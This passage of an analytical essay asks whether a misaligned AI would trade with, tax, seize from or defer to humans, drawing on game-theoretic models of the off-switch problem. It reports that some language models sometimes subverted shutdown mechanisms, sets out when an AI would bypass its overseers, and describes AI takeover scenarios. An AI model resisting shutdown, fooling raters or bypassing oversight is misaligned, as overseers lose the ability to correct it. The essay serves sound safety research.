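Dekan responds to the suggestion that an approximate model would be good enough by arguing that complex systems produce rare events that matter a great deal, and that a small human innovation or cultural shift could upset an AI's forecasts. This is true of an AI that lives among people and has to plan around them, but most of these surprises matter to the AI only because people are there to cause them. The AI could guard against them by watching people more closely or by making sure that people weren't in a position to surprise it.

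### Evidence about aliens and other AIs

One of Dekan's commenters gave a more practical reason to study people. An AI expanding into space might meet other AIs, and would want to predict their behaviour. To do so, it would have to understand the civilisations that built them. It could simulate such civilisations, but would need some real people to calibrate the simulations.

This argument applies even to an AI with no curiosity. An AI that cared only about paperclips could still lose all of them to a stronger rival, and with that much at stake, even slightly better predictions might be worth having. Humanity is also the only known species to have developed advanced technology and built AI, so an AI that discarded this evidence would have nothing else quite like it.

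But people all belong to one species with one evolutionary history, and this limits how much an AI can learn from having a lot of them. Suppose it wants to estimate how aggressive intelligent species are on average. Species differ from one another with a variance of 100 on some scale (variance is the average squared distance from the mean), and so do the members of each species. If the AI measures n people and uses their average as its estimate, the expected squared error is

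100 + 100/n

With 100 people the error is 101, and with eight billion it is still very slightly above 100. If the AI could also measure 100 members of one other species, drawn independently, the error would fall to 50.5. For this question, adding a second species reduces the error far more than adding the other eight billion people.

Living people are all one species, so an AI might learn more by studying crows and octopuses, breeding or simulating new kinds of intelligent creature, or studying the other AIs on Earth. Those AIs would exist anyway, and they may resemble whatever it eventually meets more closely than people do. None of these would fully replace human history, which provides a check on simulations because they can repeat their designers' mistakes. But most of human history has already happened, so an AI could use records of it instead of studying living people.

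The commenter who proposed calibrating simulations also thought the AI might experiment with living people. It could build thousands of planets where real people lived under a sky that was false beyond a certain distance. This would give it a continuing use for people, possibly in enormous numbers. But an AI preparing for hostile aliens might particularly want to see how societies behave in wars and famines. The commenter didn't consider this a good outcome, and warned of large-scale suffering and the death of most people.

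An AI might need such studies for a very long time, since it could take millions of years to meet aliens. But each study would probably teach it less than the one before, and once it met aliens, it could study them directly.

### What records would leave out

Even an AI with no interest in people for their own sake would have reason to collect information about them before harming them. Thorough records would probably be enough to answer most questions about how human intelligence arose and how people generally behave, but they can't include events that haven't happened yet.

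The value of this missing information depends on what the AI wants. An AI that wanted to see how humanity turns out would need humanity to continue, because no archive contains the next century. It would also have a reason not to interfere much, since otherwise it would mostly be observing its own influence. This is the most favourable case for Musk's proposal, but it assumes that someone has succeeded in giving the AI a goal about people. An AI preparing to meet rivals could probably manage with good records and some experiments, which might be very unpleasant for the people in them. An AI that only wanted to make paperclips, and expected no rivals, would need to know little more about people than whether they could get in its way.

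## The view that an AI would trade with people

An AI could want to buy things from people even if it found them dull. Most human trade works this way, since few customers are interested in who baked their bread. Defenders of this view argue that an AI would gain from trade even if it were better than people at everything, because of comparative advantage.

### How comparative advantage works

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 units of good A or 100 of good B, and a person can make 1 unit of A or 3 of B. The AI is far better at making both. But it gives up one unit of A for every unit of B it makes, whereas the person gives up only a third of a unit. Both therefore gain if the person trades each unit of B to the AI for more than a third of a unit of A but less than one unit.

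If the person works for an hour and trades the resulting 3 B to the AI for 2 A, the person gets twice as much A as they could have made alone in that hour. The AI would have given up 3 A to make those 3 B itself, so it gains 1 A.

This gain of 1 A is small for an AI that makes 100 A an hour. The AI can make 1 A itself in 36 seconds, so it loses by the trade if explaining the job and checking the work take longer than that.

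The AI's gain can grow as it improves, but only if it improves more at making one good than the other. If it becomes a hundred times better at making both, the person's hour is still worth 3 A to it, and it gains from the trade only if supervising that hour takes it less than about a third of a second. If it becomes a hundred times better at making A alone, it gives up 100 A for each B it makes, so the person's 3 B are worth 300 A to it.

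### The cost of keeping the person

The example leaves out the land and energy that the person lives on, which an AI could also use. Suppose the land and energy that support the person for an hour would yield the original AI 5 A. The person's work is worth at most 3 A to the AI, even if the AI gives nothing in return. Taking the resources is therefore better for the AI than trading, unless it would use up more than 2 A in taking them. If the AI has to give two thirds of an A for each B, it gains only 1 A from the trade, so taking the resources is better unless that would use up more than 4 A.

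Uneven improvement doesn't solve this problem. The AI could use the resources that yield 5 A to run for another three minutes and make 5 B instead, while the person makes only 3 B with them. However valuable B becomes, the AI gets more of it by using the resources itself. Comparative advantage shows who should do which job when both parties are there anyway, but not that the AI gains from having the person there.

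Property rights would help people who own land. An owner could refuse to sell, or could rent the land to the AI for nearly 5 A an hour and look for somewhere cheaper to live. But without stealing anything, the AI could still outbid other people for what they need. Someone who earns at most 3 A an hour and has to rent land at nearly 5 A can't afford to live.

### Ants

People who doubt that an AI would trade often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, thinks they have misunderstood why. Ants are weak and stupid, but they could do many things that people would gladly pay for:

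- cleaning crevices, sticky jars, the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings;
- chasing away other insects and controlling farm pests, which people have used them for since about 400 AD;
- spying, fighting in wars, and guarding buildings and cars;
- looking inside walls and under houses for leaks, rot or smoke;
- sniffing out drugs, explosives, diseases and people;
- digging tunnels for pipes, carrying glue to cracks, and sculpting or building in fine detail;
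- measuring distances in places that are hard to reach;
- killing unwanted plants, bringing nitrogen to others, and tending useful fungi, aphids and caterpillars;
- helping to make medicines;
- leaving people's houses before anyone goes to the trouble of killing them.

People can't get most of this by force, because all they can take from ants is their lives, their dirt and tiny amounts of food. The wages would also be low. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, or about $3 of sugar, and raises the wage to $5 to draw them away from foraging. Meat ants can strip a small animal's carcass at perhaps 70 grams a day, and she guesses that a small cafeteria drops less than 50 grams of crumbs. So the colony could clean the floor for $5 a day, while human cleaners charge around $35 an hour.

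On her account, the deal fails because nobody can tell the ants about it. They may also lack the concepts to understand an offer, or the memory and stable identity to keep a promise for even five minutes. AI systems and people can talk to each other, so they don't face this obstacle. An AI might have ideas that no human could follow, but the two could still strike a useful bargain with a simple message. For ants, she thinks "go over there and we won't kill you" would be enough.

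Grace concedes that ants can do many things people can't, and that there may eventually be nothing people can do that AI can't. But this need not happen as soon as AI becomes powerful. People could have niche uses for some time afterwards, and even someone with no skills can get out of the way when asked.

She is right that a large difference in power doesn't by itself rule out trade. However, her message to the ants is closer to a threat than an offer, and communication makes both possible. Her calculation also covers the ants' food but not their living space, which people rarely want for anything else. An AI might give up much more by keeping people, because they live on a planet it could use.

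### Sunlight

Yudkowsky has estimated how much sunlight superintelligences would give up by sparing the Earth, in response to the hope that they would leave it alone because the solar system is so big. He imagines them building a Dyson shell, a vast set of collectors that captures all the Sun's light. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that light, so they would lose that fraction by leaving a gap for it. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, is about $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he would hardly notice it.

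Yudkowsky compares people offering to trade for the sunlight to someone trying to sell Arnault an Oreo for $77. Arnault might value the Oreo at more than $77, but he still won't pay that much if he can get one for less elsewhere. Yudkowsky accepts David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, but denies that it shows people could do more with $77 of sunlight than a superintelligence could.

This is a very high standard. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or roughly 20 megawatts for each person alive. For people to get all of it through trade, the average person would have to be worth more to a superintelligence than anything else it could do with 20 megawatts, which is enough to run a fair-sized data centre.

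But people could live on much less energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need only 800 gigawatts. Growing food takes more energy than the food contains, but even 10 kilowatts per person would total about one two-thousandth of the Earth's present share of sunlight. So people could conceivably earn enough to survive but not enough to keep the Earth as it is.

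The comparison with Arnault also assumes that the AI doesn't care about people even slightly.

### What Ricardo's theorem assumes

Ricardo's theorem compares trading with being left alone. It assumes that neither side can seize the other's property and that each side's resources, including its labour, are fixed whether or not they trade.

The assumption that property is secure might hold for as long as courts and police can enforce the law against an AI, but it fails once an AI could win a fight with few losses. The assumption that resources are fixed may fail even earlier, because an AI with more chips and electricity can run more copies of itself, and people's resources could help to provide both. Human labour isn't fixed either, since people who can't pay for food stop working, much as horses were no longer kept for work once they earned less than the price of their feed.

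The European settlement of North America shows how trade and seizure can go together. Yudkowsky observes that Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than Native Americans' land. Those who expect an AI to trade with people point to the large markets in furs and deerskins, to land purchases, and to wampum, the shell beads that were at times legal currency in Massachusetts. But the colonists took most of the continent despite this trade. So even years of profitable trade with an AI wouldn't show that it had no plans to seize what people still owned.

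### Chips and energy

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein defend in detail the view that an AI would trade with people in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They build on the economist Noah Smith's argument that the value of human work depends on which resource an AI is short of.

Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI whose goal is to discover as many prime numbers as possible. It is better than people at everything, including maintaining its own servers. If it is short of chips, each hour of chip time it uses to steer repair robots is an hour it can't use to find primes. People don't need AI chips to live, so it gains by hiring them to maintain the servers and paying them with something that uses few chips, such as a vaccine formula it has already worked out. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for what it needs, and Salib and Goldstein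 write that its incentive is then to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

In the example with A and B, a shortage of chips makes the person's land and energy nearly worthless to the AI, because it has no spare chips to run on them. The 5 A it could get from using them falls towards zero, so trading with the person becomes the better option.

A shortage of chips protects people only until chip production catches up with the energy supply. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI might end its energy shortage by building fusion reactors. But it could also use the new energy to make more chips, and it might want people's land for the factories. Yudkowsky's superintelligences have already captured all the Sun's light, so they are almost certainly short of energy. The argument for trade is much stronger for the period before anyone can build a Dyson shell.

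### Legal rights and the cost of conflict

Even an AI that could profit from seizing people's property might be better off trading if a fight would be costly enough. Salib and Goldstein argue that the law currently encourages a fight. An AI company owns its systems and can switch off or retrain any that pursue the wrong goals, with the police and courts on its side. A capable system that expects this has a reason to strike first, and people who expect it to strike have a reason to do the same. They describe the situation with these payoffs:

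| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | people 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | people 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A legal right not to be switched off probably wouldn't prevent conflict between an AI and people. People would lose whatever the AI gained from the right, so the AI would expect them to withdraw the right when it became inconvenient. Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the rights that corporations have to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue. But courts can enforce ordinary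 bargains, such as some computing time in exchange for a vaccine. If each bargain is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 bargains both sides have gained more than the 5,000 that either could get from a successful surprise attack.

This total counts a gain in the distant future as much as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally mean only that more bargains were needed. With their numbers, this is true only if the discount is very small. If each bargain is worth over 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth less than 5,000. That limit allows a fairly generous discount of about 20% a year if there is one bargain a day, but almost none if there is one a year. The 0.06% also has to cover the chance that trade will break down.

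Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the bargains must also have no known end. If an AI knows that people will have nothing useful to sell after next year, it will soon have no trade to lose by attacking. People who foresee this have a reason to attack sooner. Salib and Goldstein also grant that mutual attack remains stable even when trade is very profitable, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trying to trade. They hope legal rights would help by showing each side that the other means to cooperate.

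They also describe a war that each side has an even chance of winning and that destroys 20% of all resources. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. But suppose the AI would win 95% of the time and the war would destroy only 2%. The AI can then expect about 93% from fighting, and people about 5%. Peace is still better for both, but the AI has no reason to accept a settlement that leaves people with more than about 7%. People may have to accept very poor terms well before the AI is strong enough to ignore the damage from a war.

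Salib and Goldstein cite some evidence that trade promotes peace among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But none of these groups could replace the other with inexpensive copies of itself. In a less encouraging example they cite, the Portuguese Inquisition seized the property of rich merchants with Jewish ancestry, even though this damaged the country's trade.

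The argument that rights would restrain an AI applies only to systems of moderate power, which might win a war with people but would run a real risk in starting one. An AI that could easily defeat humanity and needed nothing from it would have no reason to cooperate, with or without rights.

### What AI systems might do with their property

Giving AI systems property could also make them harder to restrain. *Human Indignity* (2018) warned that software with civil rights could copy itself until human votes no longer mattered, and then grant itself superior rights. Salib and Goldstein would withhold rights to reproduction, privacy and self-improvement, and take no firm position on political rights. They would also let AI systems keep their contracts and property only if the systems didn't use their wealth to become more dangerous to people. That condition is sensible, but it works only while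 people can still enforce it.

*Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) warns that even if every AI obeyed the law, superintelligent AIs might together own enough assets to influence markets and politics, or to withhold resources from people. The paper also questions the comparison between AIs and corporations, because a corporation's decisions ultimately come from humans.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving an AI inalienable ownership of its weights, the learned numbers that make up the system, and of the computing resources it needs to exist. One reason it gives for a superintelligence to stay loyal afterwards is that AI systems would want legal protection from each other. They might want this, but they could agree to protect each other's property without protecting people's. An AI that already owned its computers would also have less reason to buy computing time from people,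 which is the main thing people sell in Salib and Goldstein's example.

### Taxation instead of trade

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) models an AI that no court can restrain. It cares nothing for people and wants their zinc to make paperclips. If people can credibly punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. If it is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move their production to the territory of a less greedy AI. A sufficiently patient AI therefore takes only a little at a time, so that people stay.

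An AI without rivals never trades in this model. It either steals everything at once or taxes people, leaving them just enough to make production worthwhile. Let S be what it gets from stealing everything the first time, s what it gets in each later period from people who have lost the incentive to produce, and T what it gets from taxing them in each period. If it values the next period at δ times the present one, it prefers taxation when

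δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With S = 10, s = 1 and T = 6, the AI taxes people if δ is at least 4/9, so it needs only moderate patience. Thompson expects a digital AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He accepts that the arrangement could amount to slavery, but argues that the AI would have no reason for gratuitous cruelty and might provide healthcare and education if these raised output.

A patient AI has more reason to tax people instead of robbing them, but it also has more reason to spend years building something that replaces them, which the model leaves out. Taxation lasts only if human output remains worth having. Thompson argues from comparative advantage that it will, but he doesn't count what the AI could make with the land and energy that people use.

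Thompson also considers an AI that will deal with people only once. It steals any zinc they have already made, but it can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet. So if people make only enough for themselves, the AI has to pay in advance for more, and it does so if it is patient enough. He adapts this from a study of traders and bandits in precolonial west central Africa. But his AI can only trade with people, steal from them or ignore them. A real AI could also threaten to hurt people unless they produced more, and they would have to hold out together to resist.

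### Selling information

A buyer of information can keep it indefinitely and copy it with almost no effort, whereas a buyer of zinc has to come back for more after using it up. In the earlier example of a project that needed people's cooperation, a reliable yes or no was worth 3.2 to the AI. Hearing the same answer again is worth nothing, and the AI can share the first answer with all its copies.

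Even the first sale may bring in very little. If a thousand people know the answer, the AI needs to buy it from only one of them. Each would rather accept a low price than get nothing, so they undercut one another until the price barely covers the effort of answering. To charge anything close to 3.2, they would have to negotiate as a group, or one of them would have to know something the others didn't. In either case, the AI must also be unable to learn the answer by watching. If it can work out from sensor data why a pump keeps failing, an engineer can't charge it much for an explanation.

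People could earn a steady income from information that goes out of date. Suppose the AI repeats its project every year, and each year there is a 10% chance that people have changed their minds. A new answer is worth 0.8 if last year's answer was yes, and 1 if it was no. People could sell an answer every year, though for much less than the first one was worth. If the chance of a change is 1%, these values fall to 0.08 and 0.1.

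Several competing AI systems could each buy the same information, but the first buyer could resell it to the rest. A contract could forbid resale, though it would be hard to prove that an AI had passed on something it had learned.

Some information is harder to steal than a raw material like zinc, because an AI can't take someone's answer to a question that person has never considered. Threats may not produce a true answer either, since frightened people may say whatever they think will end the questioning. An AI that can't check the answers therefore has a reason to pay people and treat them well enough that they tell the truth, but if it can check them, threats may work just as well.

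## The view that people are the source of an AI's goals

An AI that buys answers from people wants them for some project of its own. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes building AI systems that have no such project. They would want people to get what they want, but wouldn't know at the start what that is. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, set out Russell's approach as three principles:

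- the AI's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible;
- it is initially uncertain what those preferences are;
- human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

An AI like this has a reason to watch people, ask them questions and accept correction, because it learns from them what it is supposed to achieve. But that reason comes from the objective in the first principle, which developers have to build in. The argument gives no reason to expect an AI with a different objective to care what people say.

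### Assistance games

An assistance game is a formal model of this relationship. It has two players, a person and an AI, who act in the same world. At the start, chance selects a goal, usually written θ, from a range of possible goals whose probabilities both players know. Only the person sees θ. At each step t both players act, and both receive the same reward

R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)

where sₜ is the state of the world, aₜᴴ is what the person does and aₜᴿ is what the AI (the "robot") does. The AI tries to make the expected total of these rewards as large as possible. Since it can't see θ, it has to choose its actions using only what has happened so far, including everything the person has done.

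The shared reward distinguishes assistance games from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots in which developers reward a model for responses that human raters prefer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that a model trained on ratings can gain by fooling the rater. In an assistance game, the model gains nothing by fooling the person, because the reward depends on the person's real goal rather than their opinion of the result. The model also has a reason to ask what an ambiguous request means before acting on it.

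### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot only has probabilities for its possible values. The robot moves first and has three options:

1. It can act at once, bypassing the person, for example by disabling its off switch. The person gets U.
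2. It can switch itself off. The person gets 0.
3. It can tell the person what it would like to do, and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, and gets U, or switches it off, and gets 0.

The robot wants whatever is best for the person, so its payoffs are the same as the person's. Acting at once has an expected value of E[U] and switching itself off has a value of 0, so without asking, the robot can expect the larger of the two, max(E[U], 0). If it waits, a rational person lets it go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The person therefore ends up with max(U, 0), whatever U turns out to be. The robot's incentive to defer, meaning to leave the decision to the person, is the difference:

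Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Δ is never negative. For every value of U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, Δ is greater than zero and waiting is the single best choice.

The earlier example of a project worth +10 or −8 works the same way if those numbers now measure the project's value to people. If the AI is 60% confident that people want the project, acting at once is again worth 2.8 and waiting is worth 6. The difference of 3.2 is the 40% chance that the project is unwanted multiplied by the loss of 8 that the person would prevent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their result as exactly analogous to Good's theorem.

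Neth (2025) discusses an example of Russell's in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking straight away is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If Rob is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob still prefers to ask, but by only half a unit.

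That half unit would disappear if the question annoyed Alice even slightly. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the result depends on the assumption that asking has no downside. Also, an assistant that is usually right is not very useful if it asks about everything.

### An AI with other goals

The derivation uses the same utility, U, for the robot and the person. Suppose instead that an AI only wants paperclips, and a project would give it 10 units of them whether or not people like it. If people would approve the project with probability 0.6, the AI gets 10 by acting and expects only 6 by waiting for approval. Uncertainty about human preferences gives it no reason to wait, because those preferences don't affect how many paperclips the project makes.

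Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a robot that has the right goal but treats the person's decision as a random event, like lightning. If the decision is unrelated to U, the robot learns nothing from being switched off, and waiting is never better than the best of its other options. To have a reason to wait, the robot has to want what the person wants and believe that the person's choices are evidence of what that is.

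AI systems don't acquire this attitude just by learning to be helpful. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues that gave language models tasks and warned them that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism and carried on. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority. The experiment suggests that developers would have to choose Russell's design deliberately. It isn't evidence against the design, because nobody had trained these models by solving assistance games.

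### People who make mistakes

Real people sometimes reject things they would have liked and approve things they regret. Suppose that people give the wrong answer at a rate e, whether or not they want the project. In the +10/−8 example, the robot that defers then expects

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 8 = 6 − 9.2e

Deferring is better than acting at once, which is worth 2.8, only if people's error rate e is below about 35%. If the robot is 99% confident that people want the project, deferring is worth 9.90 − 9.98e and acting is worth 9.82, so deferring is better only if e is below about 0.8%, and very few people are that reliable about anything complicated.

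The limit falls because a confident robot expects most rejections to be mistakes. In general, let p be the probability that people want the project, G what they gain if they do, and L what they lose if they don't. Deferring beats acting when

p × e × G < (1 − p) × (1 − e) × L

The left side is the expected loss from wrongly stopping good projects, and the right side is the expected saving from stopping bad ones. Multiplying both payoffs by a million doesn't change the limit, although it makes a perfect answer worth more. Raising L alone changes the limit a lot. If an unwanted project did 800 units of harm instead of 8, a robot that was 99% confident would defer to anyone who was wrong less than about 45% of the time. So the robot would still consult fairly unreliable people about decisions that could go disastrously wrong, provided it recognised the danger.

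Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A person lets the robot go ahead with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less rational person. With β = 2, someone wrongly rejects an action worth 10 to them less than 1% of the time, but rejects one worth 1 about 38% of the time. The robot's incentive to defer is greatest when it is uncertain and the person is nearly rational, and it can disappear when the robot is sure and the person is confused. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and it would be irresponsible for it to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

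This is sensible for the toddler, but a superintelligence might see adults in much the same way. Whether it would be right depends on the subject. Adults may be unable to check the design of a fusion reactor but still be the best judges of whether they want to live next to one.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, the calculations for irrational people assume that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derive a formula that works for any beliefs. It also allows people to make the two kinds of mistake at different rates. Let a be the rate at which they reject projects they want, and b the rate at which they approve projects they don't want. In the example with 99% confidence, their formula gives deferring a value of

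9.9 × (1 − a) − 0.08 × b

The robot will prefer to ask a person who approves half of the bad projects, as long as that person never rejects a good one. If the person rejects just 1% of good projects, the robot prefers to act without asking, even if they catch every bad one. This makes human oversight harder to design, because a careful overseer would normally reject whatever looks doubtful, while a confident robot has more reason to consult someone who approves nearly everything.

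Benavoli and colleagues object that Wängberg's model represents an irrational person as someone trying to minimise their own utility, which is an odd description of human error. This is a fair point about psychology, but it doesn't affect the formula, because with only two options, anyone who makes a mistake has chosen the worse one, whatever the cause.

### Deferring is different from learning

In the original example, a robot that defers to someone who is wrong 40% of the time expects 2.32, which is less than the 2.8 it gets by acting. Yet Good's theorem implies that hearing a free answer can't lower what the robot expects. Neth explains that these are consistent because a robot that defers gives up its choice of what to do, while one that only hears the person's answer keeps it. If the robot in the example could hear the answer and then decide for itself, it would act regardless of the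 answer and expect 2.8.

Neth applies this to the more confident version of Rob, which puts the value of the hotel booking at between −10 and 90. If Alice's answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being misleading, Rob does better by booking without asking. She might mishear the question, lie, or not know what she wants. For any error rate above zero, there is some level of confidence at which Rob stops deferring. Rob would still be willing to listen to Alice, but Neth does not find this reassuring because Rob could then ignore her answer.

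Rob ignores her because it estimates that she is probably mistaken, but Neth argues that this reasoning is only as good as the estimate. Suppose an AI is 99% confident that people want its projects, but in fact they want only 60% of them. It won't defer to someone who is wrong 10% of the time, so its projects are worth 2.8 each on average. If it had deferred, they would have been worth 5.08. The off-switch game was originally attractive because developers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly, since people could always stop the AI. If people make mistakes, developers need to give the AI reasonable starting beliefs about those preferences, which Neth thinks is presumably just as hard as specifying them correctly.

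Neth also questions whether every AI would value learning, because some may not meet the conditions of Good's theorem. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent following one of them may refuse free information because it might be misleading. Exact updating can also require an impractical amount of computation, so a realistic AI should assign some probability to updating incorrectly. He says that for any such probability, there is some situation where the agent should reject information.

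This second argument seems less worrying in practice than the one about misleading answers, because "some situation" may be a rare one, whereas people often misreport their preferences. Neth concedes that an AI might still defer in most cases, but he disputes the claim that its good behaviour is provable. He adds that a single failure could be irreversible, as in Russell's example of an AI that fixes the climate but permanently turns the sky orange.

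### When the AI knows things the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows and also knows U. A superintelligence would know much that its users didn't. Garber and colleagues study a version in which each side sees only part of the situation, and find that an AI may avoid being switched off even when the person is perfectly rational.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The AI has obtained some code that works on only one of the versions, and only the AI knows whether the code is legacy (for 1.0) or modern (for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

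| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code has a payoff of 0. If the AI always asks first, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 for a person with version 1.0, who therefore says no, and +2 for a person with version 2.0, who says yes. Since each version is equally likely, the overall expected payoff is 1.

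The pair can do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer from a question that the code is modern, and says yes only on version 2.0. If the AI always asked, the person could not make this inference. The four cases yield 3, −1, 0 and 5, an average of 7/4. This is the best the two can do, and it requires the AI to act without asking half the time.

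Giving the person better information can reduce deference further. In a variant, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B, with every combination equally likely:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the AI always to ask and for the person to say yes only on version 2.0. This plan is worth 1. If the person can see the whole number, the best plan is for the AI to run type A without asking and ask only about type B, which the person rejects only on version 1.0. This plan is worth 4/3. The extra information lets the pair avoid the −5 and run the code in every other case, but only if the AI asks less often.

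Garber and colleagues also prove two simpler results: an AI can always defer without any loss if the person knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. The same results hold if one side can tell the other everything it has seen. An AI would therefore have no need to wait for the decision of a person who could explain all their relevant knowledge to it. It could always defer if it could explain everything it knew to the person, but a superintelligence might know far too much to do that. A little communication may not help. In one of their constructions, adding just one message to those the AI can choose from takes it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

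The AI in these examples bypasses people to benefit them, so it is hardly rebelling. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoffs in a model may leave out some things people care about, possibly including being asked. They assume a rational person, free feedback and a single decision, and don't know how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

### Learning from choices before deciding

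The off-switch game begins with the robot uncertain about U and doesn't specify where its beliefs come from. Benavoli and colleagues turn the game into a signalling game by adding an earlier step, in which the person sends a message containing some of their choices. The robot uses these choices to estimate the person's preferences, then acts, does nothing or defers.

One example involves a robot and a cook who wants a good risotto. The robot doesn't know how much butter the cook likes, but it learns that the cook prefers 6.5 units to 3.5, 7 to 5, and so on. From eight such comparisons it produces a curve showing how much the cook probably likes each amount, with a band of uncertainty around it. After 30 comparisons the curve is more accurate. Even so, choices like these reveal only the order of the cook's preferences, not how much better one risotto is than another.

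In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the cook picks almost at random between two risottos that are nearly equally good, but nearly always picks the better one when the difference is large. They find that a robot stays under the supervision of a perfectly rational person whether or not it keeps track of its own uncertainty, but stays under the supervision of someone like the cook only if it does. A system that produces a single best estimate of what people want and treats it as correct has no reason to tolerate their mistakes. This matters in practice because ordinary neural networks produce such single estimates unless developers add some measure of uncertainty.

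In the later paper by Benavoli and colleagues, the person can't compare some of the options. Developers who train language models often show people two answers and make them pick one. Someone who can't rank the two may pick one today and the other tomorrow, which will look irrational to the robot. A robot defers less to people it considers irrational, so forcing them to choose could weaken its reason to listen to them. Letting people say that they can't compare the options would avoid this.

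The same paper proposes giving absolute priority to shutdown instructions, so that no amount of success at a task could make up for disobeying one. Unlike the AI in the original argument, one built this way would obey the instruction even if people had nothing to teach it.

### Building an assistant in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved only very small assistance games, usually with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In it, a person and an AI assistant build a house together in a simplified version of the computer game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the person can see the house's blueprint. Every correct placement or removal of a block earns both a point, and every incorrect one loses them one.

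A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, did badly at this. Early in training the assistant's blocks were usually wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best of several modified versions built 7% of the house. One modification departed slightly from a shared reward by rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

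Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go by searching through possible future moves. AlphaZero can search because it is given the rules, including how to determine who has won. The assistant is not given the goal or the person's next action, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both and searches using the predictions. This assistant built 27% of the house. A simulated person working with it took 158 building actions instead of 200, and the pair finished 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the simulated person alone.

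The simulated person was important, so Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared several ways of imitating them. Programs that tried to build as efficiently as possible predicted people's actions poorly and finished 79% or more of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Programs that copied the recordings predicted individual actions well but built too slowly. A combination of copying and planning matched people best overall, and the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

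They then tested AssistanceZero with real people, each of whom built the same house five times. After a practice round, participants built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate the expert, in random order. They rated the imitator 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how it responded to correction. If it had built a wall too high and someone removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

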